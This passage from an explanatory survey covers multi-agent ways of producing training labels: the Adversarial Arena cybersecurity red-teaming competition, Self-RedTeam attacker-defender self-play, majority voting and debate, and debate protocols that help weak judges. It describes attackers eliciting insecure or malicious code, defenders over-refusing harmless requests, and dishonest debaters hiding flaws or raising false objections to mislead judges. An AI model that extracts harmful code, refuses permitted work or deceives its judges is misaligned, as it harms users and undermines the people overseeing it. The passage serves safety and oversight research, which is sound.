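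Liao and colleagues also had GPT-4 check every message for lies about the player's values, impossible proposals and proposals that broke an agreement. On a sample of 100 messages, its verdicts matched the researchers' 92 per cent of the time. The share of faulty messages fell from 27 to 6 per cent in the semi-competitive game and from 24 to 4 per cent in the cooperative one, so honesty was evidently compatible with winning in these games. But if faults occurred independently at a rate of 6 per cent, 46 per cent of ten-message dialogues would contain at least one. Because the filter keeps or drops whole transcripts, faulty messages can still enter training. Liao and colleagues used the check only for measurement, but a developer could use it to remove faulty messages from high-scoring games.

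### Attack and defence between rival teams

In safety training, the attacker tries to make the defender give a harmful reply, and the developer wants examples of the defender refusing or answering safely. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, ICLR 2026 workshop) describes a competition that collected such conversations about cybersecurity. Five university teams built attackers, which sought insecure code, malicious code or detailed help with cyberattacks. Five others built defenders, all from the same coding model with eight billion parameters.

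In each of four tournaments, every attacker met every defender in 200 conversations of up to five exchanges. Of the resulting 20,000 conversations, 19,683 remained after the organisers discarded incomplete ones.

A program first scanned the defender's Python code for security weaknesses. If it found any, the attacker won. Otherwise, three people with cybersecurity experience read the conversation and decided by majority vote. Goyal and colleagues give the votes for 3,900 conversations, of which the attacker won 593. One of the three annotators dissented in 369 of the attacker's wins, or 62 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of the defender's wins. A developer who needs reliable examples of harmful replies could keep only the unanimous verdicts, but would lose most of the examples.

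The organisers' scoring rules discouraged two cheap ways to win. An attacker could repeat one successful attack, and a defender could refuse everything. The scores were

attacker = success rate × (diversity / 100)

defender = success rate × (usefulness / 100)⁴

An attacker that succeeds 40 per cent of the time with a diversity of 50 scores 20, while one that succeeds 30 per cent of the time with a diversity of 80 scores 24. A defender that stops 95 per cent of attacks but has a usefulness of 80 scores 39, while a fully useful defender that stops 85 per cent scores 85.

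The diversity score measures how little the wording of successful attacks overlaps, so paraphrases of one idea count as diverse. Attackers also found insecure code easier to obtain than help with malicious tasks, and concentrated on it later in the competition. Goyal and colleagues suggest scoring attackers by the harmonic mean of their success rates on the different goals, which is low if any one rate is low.

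Having several teams made the data somewhat more varied. Goyal and colleagues compared conversations using a language model's internal representation of each one, and found an average distance of 0.290 between conversations with the same attacker and 0.321 between those with different attackers. If each attacker supplied a fifth of the data, the average distance in the combined set would be about 0.315, or 8 per cent more than for a typical single attacker. The tournaments also differed from one another. The average distance was 0.302 within a tournament and 0.327 between tournaments. This doesn't show that the later tournaments were better or more varied, though Goyal and colleagues take it as a sign that the data grew richer over time.

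For training, they selected conversations by what the defender's replies contained rather than by who won. One set contains the 9,942 conversations in which the scanner found no insecure code, and the other contains the 13,336 in which the annotators found no malicious code or help. The second set has 3,394 more conversations than the first, so at least that many of its conversations contain code the scanner flagged. A developer who wants a model to be safe in both respects would have to apply both filters. As with question filters, missed faults do more harm here than false alarms.

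Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct on each set. The share of secure code on one benchmark rose from 72.6 to 86.0 per cent, and the share of malicious requests refused on another rose from 57.1 to 73.9 per cent. The paper's headline gains of 18.47 and 29.42 per cent are relative to the starting scores. The tests don't measure whether the fine-tuned models also refuse more harmless requests. They also compare these models only with the original, so a similar number of safe replies from an ordinary generator might have worked as well.

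### One model as attacker and defender

Self-RedTeam replaces the teams with one model that plays both roles. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), each game starts with a harmful or harmless request. The attacker rewrites the request, and the defender answers it. Each player reasons before writing, and neither its opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning. Each player has only one turn, so the system doesn't have to divide credit among several messages.

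The judge is a safety classifier, a model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. It classifies both the prompt and the reply this way, and also detects whether the reply is a refusal. If each part of the reward is worth one point, the defender's rewards are as follows.

| Prompt | Reply | For harm | For refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe reply without a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
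| Harmful | Harmful reply | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful, safe reply | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker competes for the same points, so it can also win by provoking the refusal of a harmless request. It earns an extra reward for keeping harmful prompts harmful and harmless prompts harmless when it rewrites them. Without this reward, it could make every request harmful, and the defender could then do well by always refusing. Both players also earn a reward for using the required format.

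Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a simpler version of the game at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose a plain refusal scores 0 and a harmful reply scores below 0. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt led to a negative score, the attacker would do better by always sending that prompt, so the game wouldn't be at equilibrium. Every reply must therefore score at least 0.

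Real training may never reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means only safe according to the reward model. If the classifier misses a kind of harmful reply, the defender isn't penalized for giving it and the attacker isn't rewarded for provoking it. If the classifier wrongly flags harmless replies, the attacker can earn points by provoking those. Developers should therefore have people check samples of the rounds won by each side.

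The experiments covered five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The self-play attacker's prompts were 17.8 per cent more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The prompts written against the fixed defender converged on a few themes, presumably because the attacker could keep exploiting the same weaknesses. On models that had already been through safety training, self-play reduced the rate of successful attacks by 95 per cent in the best case across 14 benchmarks.

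Training only on the game's rewards could make the model worse at open-ended conversation, so Liu, Jiang and colleagues offer the option of fine-tuning it at the same time on ordinary replies it had generated itself.

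## Using agreement among debaters as the label

In cooperative debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and vote. The most common answer becomes the label, as in R-Zero. Replies that reached that answer serve as good training examples, and the others can serve as bad ones.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) includes a debate in which three copies of a small model had to work out how far a car can go on a full tank of 12 gallons if it used 4 gallons over 100 miles. One copy correctly answered 300 miles, and the other two answered 48. After they read each other's solutions, the majority still voted for 48. A system that trains on this debate will prefer the wrong replies to the right one. The method therefore depends on how often the majority is right.

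### What a vote can add

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that five answerers are each right 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

If five debaters answer independently and each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 31.7 per cent of the time, so voting makes things worse. The vote is exactly as accurate as one debater if all five always give the same answer.

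Wrong answers do less harm when they differ from one another. If each of five answerers is right 40 per cent of the time and no two wrong answers match, the right answer gets the most votes whenever at least two answerers give it, which happens 66 per cent of the time. It is plausible that slips in long calculations produce different wrong answers. This is less likely on multiple-choice questions, or on questions with a tempting mistake such as the 80-euro answer to the coat problem.

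Another problem is that copies of one model can share its blind spots even when their replies to each question are independent random samples, because the model's chance of success varies between questions. Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 30 per cent of the time on the other half, again with two possible answers.

| Questions | One reply right | Majority of five right |
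|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 90% | 99% |
| Harder half | 30% | 16% |
| All | 60% | 58% |

A single reply is right 60 per cent of the time on average, as in the first example, but this time voting lowers accuracy. The majority answers are almost perfect as labels on the easier half of the questions and wrong five times in six on the harder half. Adding copies widens this gap. A developer therefore can't tell from average accuracy whether voting will help, but can find out by comparing single replies with majority answers on a few hundred questions with known answers.

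Samanta and colleagues ran this kind of check on 742 problems. Majority replies were right 68.0 per cent of the time, and minority replies 28.1 per cent. Since two different answers to one problem can't both be right, labelling by majority meant rejecting each correct minority reply in favour of a wrong one. Agreement was still a much better guide than the model's own confidence. Replies that the model gave a high probability were right 51.5 per cent of the time, and those it gave a low probability 33.2 per cent.

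### Turning debates into training records

Four systems use different parts of a debate. *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) trains separate answerers and critics. *Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses the winning answer to reward a single model. Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), by Samanta and colleagues, contrasts winning replies with losing ones. *Parameters vs. Context* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a system for questions with unreliable source documents, which sorts the debaters' answers by comparing them with a known answer.

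| System | Who debates | Source of the label | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiagent Finetuning | Three copies, two rounds | Final vote | First replies for answerers, whole exchanges for critics |
| Debate, Train, Evolve | Usually three models, up to five rounds of revision | Unanimity or final vote | Questions with a reward for the winning answer |
| MACA | Three copies, two rounds | Final vote | Preferred and rejected final replies |
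| TRACE | The model to be trained, a stronger critic and a judge, up to five rounds | Known answer | Right and wrong answers, marked by source of knowledge |

Multiagent Finetuning starts with six copies of the same model, three as answerers and three as critics. The answerers reply first, then each critic reads a summary of the other replies and writes a revised answer. Each answerer trains on its own first replies that match the answer that wins the final vote. Each critic trains on exchanges that ended in the winning answer. The developer sets what share of these exchanges began with a different answer, so the critic practises both changing an answer and keeping it.

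Subramaniam and colleagues trained on 500 questions per task and tested on another 500. These are the percentages correct on the easier levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | One reply | Vote of three | Debate | One reply after training a single model | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 48.9 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 4B | 45.6 | 47.2 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 58.8 |
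| Mistral 7B | 16.6 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 46.8 | 47.2 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 57.4 |

The high scores in the last column come from a system that needs six trained models and a debate for every test question. The column before it is more relevant to a developer who wants one better model, because it shows a single model trained on the debate results and answering alone. That model scores 0.6 to 4.6 points higher than the untrained model, with standard errors of about two points on most scores. On grade-school problems, the same training raised Mistral from 35.6 to 51.2 and Llama-3 from 75.0 to 81.6, while GPT-3.5 fell from 75.6 to 75.0. Separate models had a clear advantage when training was repeated. Over five rounds, the full system with Phi-3 rose from 58.8 to 66.0 on MATH, while a version with a single trained model stopped improving after the first round.

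Debate, Train, Evolve produces one model that answers without a debate. During the debates, a prompt tells each copy to look for errors in its own answer, criticise two others, and change its answer only if it can add a new step of reasoning. This halved the rate at which copies adopted a wrong answer from another copy without new reasoning, from 0.28 to 0.13 on GSM-Plus, a harder version of a grade-school mathematics test. The system stores the winning answer with a shortened rationale and trains the model by GRPO. For a reply of *L* tokens, the reward is

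2 × (1 if the answer matches the winning one, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × (1 if the format is right, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × exp(−*L*/120).

A correctly formatted reply of 120 tokens gets a reward of about 2.68 if it matches the answer the debate selected and 0.68 if it doesn't. The formula doesn't include the shortened rationale, so under this reward the debate affects training only through the answer it selects. A plain vote that selected the same answers would produce the same rewards. The paper's implementation notes also list a reward for "answer correctness" without specifying whether replies are compared with the winning answer or the dataset's own.

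Srivastava and colleagues trained six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On GSM-Plus, training raised the score for a single reply by 8.9 points on average, with gains ranging from 6.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 13.9 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A single reply after training also beat a debate among untrained copies by 2.4 points on average. On GSM8K, the original grade-school test, the changes ranged from a gain of 10.3 points to a loss of 2.4. A second round of debate and training added at most 0.8 points and often lowered the score.

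Much of the benefit came from questions that required no debate. When Srivastava and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B only on questions where the copies initially disagreed, it scored 51.6 on GSM-Plus. Adding the questions with immediate agreement raised the score to 55.9. The larger training set may itself explain the gain, but the added labels came from agreement alone.

MACA also trains on the replies that lose the vote. It pairs each final reply that gives the winning answer with each one that gives a different answer, and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the first. The prompt for each pair includes the other copies' earlier replies, so the model also practises reading them. A unanimous vote gives no pairs. When three copies debate and all give different answers, the system picks a winner at random. With a two-billion-parameter Qwen model before this training, 45.6 per cent of debates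 on GSM8K ended with no two answers matching, so nearly half of the labels were random picks among the answers given.

The four models in the main experiments had between two and eight billion parameters, and each trained on 1,500 questions per dataset. Llama-8B gained the most on MATH, where the accuracy of a single reply rose from 22.9% to 46.0%. On GSM8K it rose from 57.9% to 77.4%, while fine-tuning on the winning replies alone lowered it to 42.1%. Srivastava and colleagues also found that imitating winning answers worked worst, but they got their best results from GRPO. Samanta and colleagues got better results from preference training than from GRPO on three of their four models, so neither method can be recommended in general.

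TRACE trains a model that reads a retrieved passage before answering, where either the passage or the model's own memory may be wrong. This model, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, proposes answers, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model criticises them, and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model decides when to stop. The system then compares every candidate with the known answer. For example, if the model first names the right capital city from memory but switches during the debate to the wrong one given in the passage, TRACE marks the record "internal", because the model's own knowledge was right. It then trains the model towards the right answer and lowers the probability of the wrong one. A vote would have made the wrong city the label if the debaters had settled on it.

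Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on simple questions with misleading passages from 11.3 to 37.5 per cent. The untrained model scored 32.3 per cent without any passage. With correct passages, accuracy rose from 74.4 to 86.9 per cent, so the model hadn't just learned to ignore what it read. Debate accounts for a small part of these gains. Over six sets of questions, average accuracy was 62.8 per cent when Huang and colleagues trained without debate, 64.1 per cent when one model played all the roles, and 65.5 per cent with the stronger critic and judge. A separate training term that discourages answers from stopping too early added 4.1 points, more than debate did.

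### Debate against a plain vote

Three copies that debate for two rounds write six replies, but most comparisons use a vote among only three. In the example with two possible answers and 60 per cent accuracy, going from three independent replies to six (with ties broken at random) raises the vote's accuracy from 64.8 to 68.3 per cent without any debate. A debate therefore has to beat the six-reply vote to show that the discussion helped.

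*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the effect of debate from that of voting. Across seven benchmarks, voting alone accounted for most of the gains usually credited to debate. Choi, Zhu and Li explain this with a mathematical model in which a debater's belief in the right answer is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. In this model, a debater with a 60 per cent chance of being right before it reads the others' responses still has, on average, a 60 per cent chance afterwards, because persuasion moves debaters towards the right answer as much as away from it.

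In that case, agreement can even be harmful. If three copies are each still right 60 per cent of the time but come to agree completely, the accuracy of their majority vote drops from 64.8 to 60 per cent. The theorem applies to an idealised debater, and Choi, Zhu and Li report that debate helps more when revisions are biased towards correct answers.

Records of real debates partly fit this picture. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, Srivastava and colleagues counted how often an answer changed during debates among three copies of a model. With Qwen2.5-14B, 84 answers changed from right to wrong and 85 from wrong to right. With the 1.5B model, 193 changed from right to wrong and 333 from wrong to right, so debate helped the individual debaters. Samanta and colleagues found that reading the other replies lowered the average accuracy of untrained models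 in five of eight cases. On GSM8K, Llama-3B fell from 57.3 to 49.2 per cent, while the smallest model, Qwen-2B, improved from 23.0 to 35.1. Even an improvement like this can come from copying the majority, which makes individual replies more accurate without changing the result of the vote.

The appendices of *Debate, Train, Evolve* contain a plain vote among three samples, which can be set beside debates among three copies.

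| Qwen2.5 model | GSM8K, vote | GSM8K, debate | GSM-Plus, vote | GSM-Plus, debate | ARC-Challenge, vote | ARC-Challenge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75.8 | 75.1 | 52.1 | 53.3 | 73.6 | 72.1 |
| 3B | 86.3 | 87.6 | 64.1 | 68.0 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| 7B | 92.2 | 92.4 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| 14B | 94.1 | 94.8 | 72.5 | 72.3 | 94.2 | 94.8 |

On average, debate scored less than half a point higher than the plain vote on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 2.4 points higher on GSM-Plus. On CommonsenseQA, the plain vote scored higher for seven of nine models. Debate also used more replies than the vote whenever the copies disagreed.

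The GSM-Plus scores are also erratic. The 14B model scores 77.3 with two debaters, 72.3 with three and 78.1 with seven, and the paper's main results give 77.3 as the score for three. Debate may well help on these harder problems, but scores this inconsistent are weak evidence that it does.

Comparisons between debate and a single reply are even less reliable. Srivastava and colleagues included debates among identical copies of a model that always choose the most probable next token. These copies all give the same answer, so there is nothing to debate and the vote can't change the result. Yet in the appendix, nine of ten models score 1.4 to 3.8 points higher on CommonsenseQA in these debates than they do alone. The single model must have run under different conditions, which could also explain a similar amount of the gain credited to real debates.

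Samanta and colleagues tested the two kinds of label as training data by training four models with DPO on votes among first replies and on votes after debate, using MATH and GSM8K. The debate version did better in all eight cases, by between 1.4 and 14.4 points. This is the best evidence in favour of debate. But the debate labels came from six replies and the plain-vote labels from three, and the debate version's training prompts contained the other copies' replies. With GRPO in place of DPO, plain-vote labels did slightly better than debate labels on Qwen-2B, with gains of 18.0 points against 16.7 on MATH and 24.5 against 23.8 on GSM8K. But on Llama-3B, the same GRPO training lowered the GSM8K score by 22.3 points.

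A developer can test whether debate gives a particular model better training labels than a plain vote by labelling the same questions twice, once by a vote among six independent replies and once by a debate that produces six replies. The developer then trains one copy of the model on each set, using the same method, and compares their scores. If the scores are close, the vote is the better choice, because the model can generate all six replies at the same time and doesn't have to process long prompts containing other replies.

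### What training on agreement can teach

A model that solves a problem in six attempts out of ten knows enough to solve it but doesn't do so reliably. Training on the majority answer can make it succeed nearly every time. MACA training raised the share of Qwen-2B's GSM8K debates that ended unanimously from 13.4 to 43.4 per cent. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, training raised agreement among Llama-3B's samples from 49.5 to 68.5 per cent and accuracy from 45.1 to 60.9 per cent when the model had enough room to finish its replies. Most of the new agreement was therefore on right answers. If agreement had risen much faster than accuracy, that would have been a warning sign of the collapse seen under an agreement reward.

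The labels needn't be very accurate for this to work. Samanta and colleagues repeated the DPO training with correct answers from the datasets, and the debate labels gave better single replies in six of eight comparisons, even though many majority replies were wrong. This suggests that label accuracy wasn't what limited learning, and that the model probably learned something from the winning replies besides the right answers.

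Part of what the model learned was how to finish its replies within the token limit. Samanta and colleagues cut off every reply at 256 tokens in their main experiments to save computation, and 82.8 per cent of the untrained Qwen-2B's replies on MATH hit that limit. A reply that is cut off has no final answer and can't count towards a majority, so preferring majority replies also means preferring shorter ones.

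Training Llama-3B on three mathematics datasets raised its MATH score from 32.0 to 53.2, but doubling the token limit raised the untrained model's score to 60.8. With the larger limit, training added only 6.4 points on MATH and lowered the GSM8K score by 0.2. Samanta and colleagues attribute at least 69 per cent of each gain to better reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Qwen-2B supports their view better, since training still added 15.6 and 24.6 points on the two tests with the larger limit.

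Agreement can't supply knowledge that none of the copies has. On 40 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, Qwen-2B solved none within 256 tokens, either before or after training on the easier datasets. With 512 tokens, it solved 5.0 per cent before training and 12.5 per cent after. Training on easier problems can make right answers more frequent once the model already produces a few.

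Agreement also cannot correct a mistake that most copies share, and adding copies makes the label less likely to be correct. If each copy gives the correct answer of 75 euros for the coat 40 per cent of the time and 80 euros otherwise, a majority vote among 101 copies is correct only about 2 per cent of the time.

There is little evidence that mixing debaters from different model families helps, though they might not share the same mistakes. On CommonsenseQA, one copy of Qwen2.5-3B and two of Phi-mini reached 76.1 per cent in debate, compared with 75.2 for three copies of the Qwen model and 73.2 for three of Phi-mini. Two Qwen copies and one Phi-mini scored 74.8, and a plain vote among three samples of the Qwen model alone reached 76.9. Mixing also would not remove errors that different families learned from similar training text. A small set of questions with known answers is a more dependable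 safeguard. The developer can use it to find the kinds of question on which the majority is less accurate than a single reply, then leave those out of training or get their labels elsewhere.

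## Testing whether a critique makes the judge's label more accurate

When every copy of a model incorrectly answers that a coat costs 80 euros, a vote among them will select that wrong answer. A copy instructed to attack the answer may still find the error, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Competitive debate relies on this difference, and the judge reads the objection before deciding the label.

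### The answer that survives the strongest critique

Let J(*a*, *c*) be the score, from 0 to 1, that the judge gives answer *a* after reading critique *c*. The critic wants a low score and the answerer a high one, so the answerer does best with the answer that holds up against the most damaging critique:

max over *a* of [min over *c* of J(*a*, *c*)].

Here are some invented scores for the coat question.

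| What the judge has read | "80 euros" (wrong) | "75 euros" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| The answer and the best true objection to it | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The answer and the best objection of any kind | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Without a critic, the answerer scores higher by giving the wrong answer, 80 euros, than the right one, 75 euros. A critic that makes only true objections can lower the wrong answer's score by pointing out that the cut applies to 100 euros. Its only objection to the right answer is that the working is too brief, so 75 euros scores 0.5 and 80 euros scores 0.2. But if the critic also falsely claims that equal percentage increases and decreases always cancel, and the judge believes it, the right answer's score falls to 0.1 and 80 euros again scores higher.

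The argument therefore holds only if the judge recognises a real flaw when it is pointed out and isn't fooled by an invented one. The critic must be able to find the flaw, and the answerer must be able to give the right answer at least occasionally. Both players must also come close to their best play during training. The scores needn't be accurate. In the second row, the critique lowers the right answer's score too, but only the ranking matters because GRPO compares replies to the same question.

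Longer debates are meant to help when one good objection isn't enough for the judge to check an answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The answerer traces the function, the critic disputes a call to a library, and the answerer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge now has to check only a version number. In the idealised theory, the answerer can win against every possible reply if and only if its answer is right.

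### Flaws that neither player can find

The main theoretical difficulty is that a dishonest answerer can break an easy question into hard pieces. Suppose it defends a wrong answer with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. If the critic must challenge a single step, it picks a true one 99 times in 100 and loses, even though both players may know that the answer is wrong. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it also arose unprompted in earlier debate experiments.

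One solution is to make the answerer write out the whole argument in a form the judge can follow, but this gives up the reduction in work that made debate attractive. Prover-estimator debate changes the critic's task instead. The critic, now called the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true. The answerer, or prover, must then pick a step and claim its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step. In the example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99 per cent. The prover can't show that any of these figures is clearly wrong, even though together they allow for the conclusion being false. If neither player can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

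Some sound arguments lose in the same way. If a right answer depends on all 100 steps, the estimator can still slightly lower the probability it gives each one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if it can find a *stable* argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the steps don't greatly change the conclusion. A program backed by many overlapping tests is closer to stable than one whose correctness depends on a long chain of claims. They also guarantee, without requiring stability, that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using about as much computation as its opponent.

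These theorems are about idealised players, and they depend on precise definitions. A later version of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The theorems don't show whether a language model can learn to give suitable probabilities.

### Learning what the judge accepts

A winning strategy helps a player only if the player can find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that most earlier theory assumes the players already know how the judge decides. In their model, questions arrive one at a time, and the players see the judge's verdict on each debate but never the right answer.

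A critic that only minimises its worst-case losses has no reason to object to anything, because against a perfect answerer it loses every debate whatever it does. Lechner and colleagues construct a tiny game in which such a critic can echo the answerer, and on average at least a quarter of the answers are wrong, however long the game runs. If the critic instead minimises its *regret*, which counts only the debates it could have won, the players make at most 1.5 mistakes on average in the entire game.

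Opposition isn't always the best arrangement, even when players minimise regret. In another constructed game, opposed players who each minimise their worst-case regret can get half of the questions wrong, while cooperating players can limit themselves to one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. They built these games to prove that such failures are possible, so the results don't show how common they are.

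Their result on judge errors is more worrying. In one game, cooperating players with a perfect judge make fewer than nine mistakes on average, no matter how many questions they face. If the judge's verdict is corrupted in 100 rounds, they can make at least 150. In harder games each corrupted verdict can cause more mistakes, because the total can grow with the number of corrupted verdicts multiplied by the number of mistakes the players would make with a perfect judge. Corruption does much less harm to a learner that sees the right label after each round, except when the label is corrupted, and its error rate settles near the share of corrupted labels. These are also worst-case results, and the small model that Kenton and colleagues trained on a weaker judge's verdicts did improve for a while.

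### Five pairs of debaters and judges

Theory doesn't establish whether existing models meet the conditions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker judge label a stronger model's answers. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had found that debate helped a judge who couldn't see the passage the debaters were quoting, but Kenton and colleagues had found weak or no gains when the judge could see everything, so part of the benefit may have come from showing the judge hidden evidence. In the 2026 tests, the judge always saw the full problem and the answer.

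The stronger model first writes an answer. A second copy, the critic, states whether it agrees and why, and both copies then make speeches to the judge. Neither player has to argue for something it rejects. Unlike the game described above, this one is not zero-sum, since the critic may agree and both players can win. The baseline is *consultancy*, in which the answerer defends the same kind of answer without a critic.

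The coding tasks were 976 competition problems from CodeContests+, which has hidden tests. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*. For one class of answers, F1 is

2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

In the F1 for right answers, a hit is a right answer that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong one that it accepts, and a miss is a right one that it rejects. F1 for wrong answers is calculated the same way, with rejection in place of acceptance, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts everything is 70 per cent accurate, but its F1 is 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that accepts 65 of the right answers and rejects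 20 of the wrong ones is 85 per cent accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.81. Macro-F1 is a good measure here because an answerer's speeches tend to make judges accept more answers, both right and wrong.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
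| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | 14.0 | 6.1 to 22.7 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | 15.7 | 6.2 to 25.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 | −0.9 to 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | −3.4 to 3.1 |

Debate clearly helped in three pairs. In the other two, the tests could easily have missed a gain smaller than three to five points, so they rule out a large benefit but not a slight one.

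Accuracy improved mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. With the larger Qwen pair, wrongly accepted answers fell from 16.0 to 8.7 per cent of all answers. They fell from 18.3 to 8.3 per cent with Gemini and from 27.7 to 18.5 per cent with Opus, while the share of right answers wrongly rejected hardly changed. If a developer trained on the answers accepted in the Qwen test, about 11 per cent of the examples would be wrong, down from about 19 per cent without the critique.

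Elasky and colleagues argue that false acceptances matter most, because they teach the model bad reasoning, while a false rejection only withholds a reward. This holds when the developer discards rejected answers, but under GRPO, rejecting a right answer can make the model less likely to produce it.

The gain also depends on how well the judge does without help. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the answerer's defence and to work through an example itself. With simpler instructions, the Qwen judge's score in consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77 and its score in debate barely changed, so the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate. When the 122B model also served as judge, the gain was 3.3 points with the original instructions and a statistically uncertain 1.9 with the simpler ones. The researchers didn't repeat the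 logic tests with other instructions, so the gains on those tests could be inflated too.

More text alone doesn't explain the benefit. Adding a second consultant, with its own answer and defence, made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pair and lowered the smaller pair's score by 5.6 points. A defence does give the judge some information. On the logic puzzles, showing the Gemini judge a defence along with the answer cut its rejections of right answers from 10.8 to 0.8 per cent of the total, but also made it accept more wrong ones.

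### Why the critique helped some judges and not others

A critic does not always help, even when a model is better at checking answers than at writing them. All five debaters were better at checking, solving 60 to 74 per cent of the problems and classifying 76 to 91 per cent of answers correctly, but debate added nothing in two of the pairs.

Elasky and colleagues found two other differences. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The macro-F1 scores below, multiplied by 100, are estimated from the published error rates and are accurate to about two points. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

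| Debater and judge | Judge, answer only | Critic's own verdict | Judge, after one critique | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66 | 86 | 85 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 74 | 90 | 90 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62 | 74 | 76 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 79 | 73 | 77 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 73 | 74 | 75 | 67% → 53% |

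Elasky and colleagues describe the gpt-oss critic as slightly behind its judge, though in these figures it is about six points behind. A judge that deferred to this critic would be less accurate than one that ignored it.

In the successful pairs, the judge ended up only about as accurate as the critic. A developer with these models could therefore drop the judge and use the critic's "agree" or "disagree" as the label, with nearly the same accuracy. However, the critic received no training reward here. A judge becomes necessary once training rewards the critic for winning, because the critic can then earn reward by raising false objections.

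Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the tests can't separate their effects. The three successful pairs were also the most capable ones. The figures on checking come from Claude Opus, which read the transcripts and classified what the judge had done. Nobody compared its classifications with a person's. The fall from 82 to 31 per cent is too large to dismiss as noise, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

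Two transcripts show the Qwen judge assessing the same program with and without a critic. The problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The program rejected values of *s* below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and one easy case, and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it again, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, found that any three-node tree has a total of at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and rejected the program.

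In the other case, a gpt-oss program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right output was 1. The critic named this input but wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge wrote a table of checks in which it claimed that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, although the program had no such rule. It then accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99. The critique gave the judge enough information to find the bug by running the code or reading it carefully, but the judge did neither.

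Critics also made false objections. They rejected correct answers in less than 2 per cent of all cases on the logic puzzles and in 3 to 11 per cent on the coding problems. Elasky and colleagues suggest that it is easier to invent a plausible account of what a program does than a plausible rule for a puzzle with several worked examples. One critic traced a correct program but left out a line that updated a counter. When the answerer pointed this out, the critic repeated the trace.

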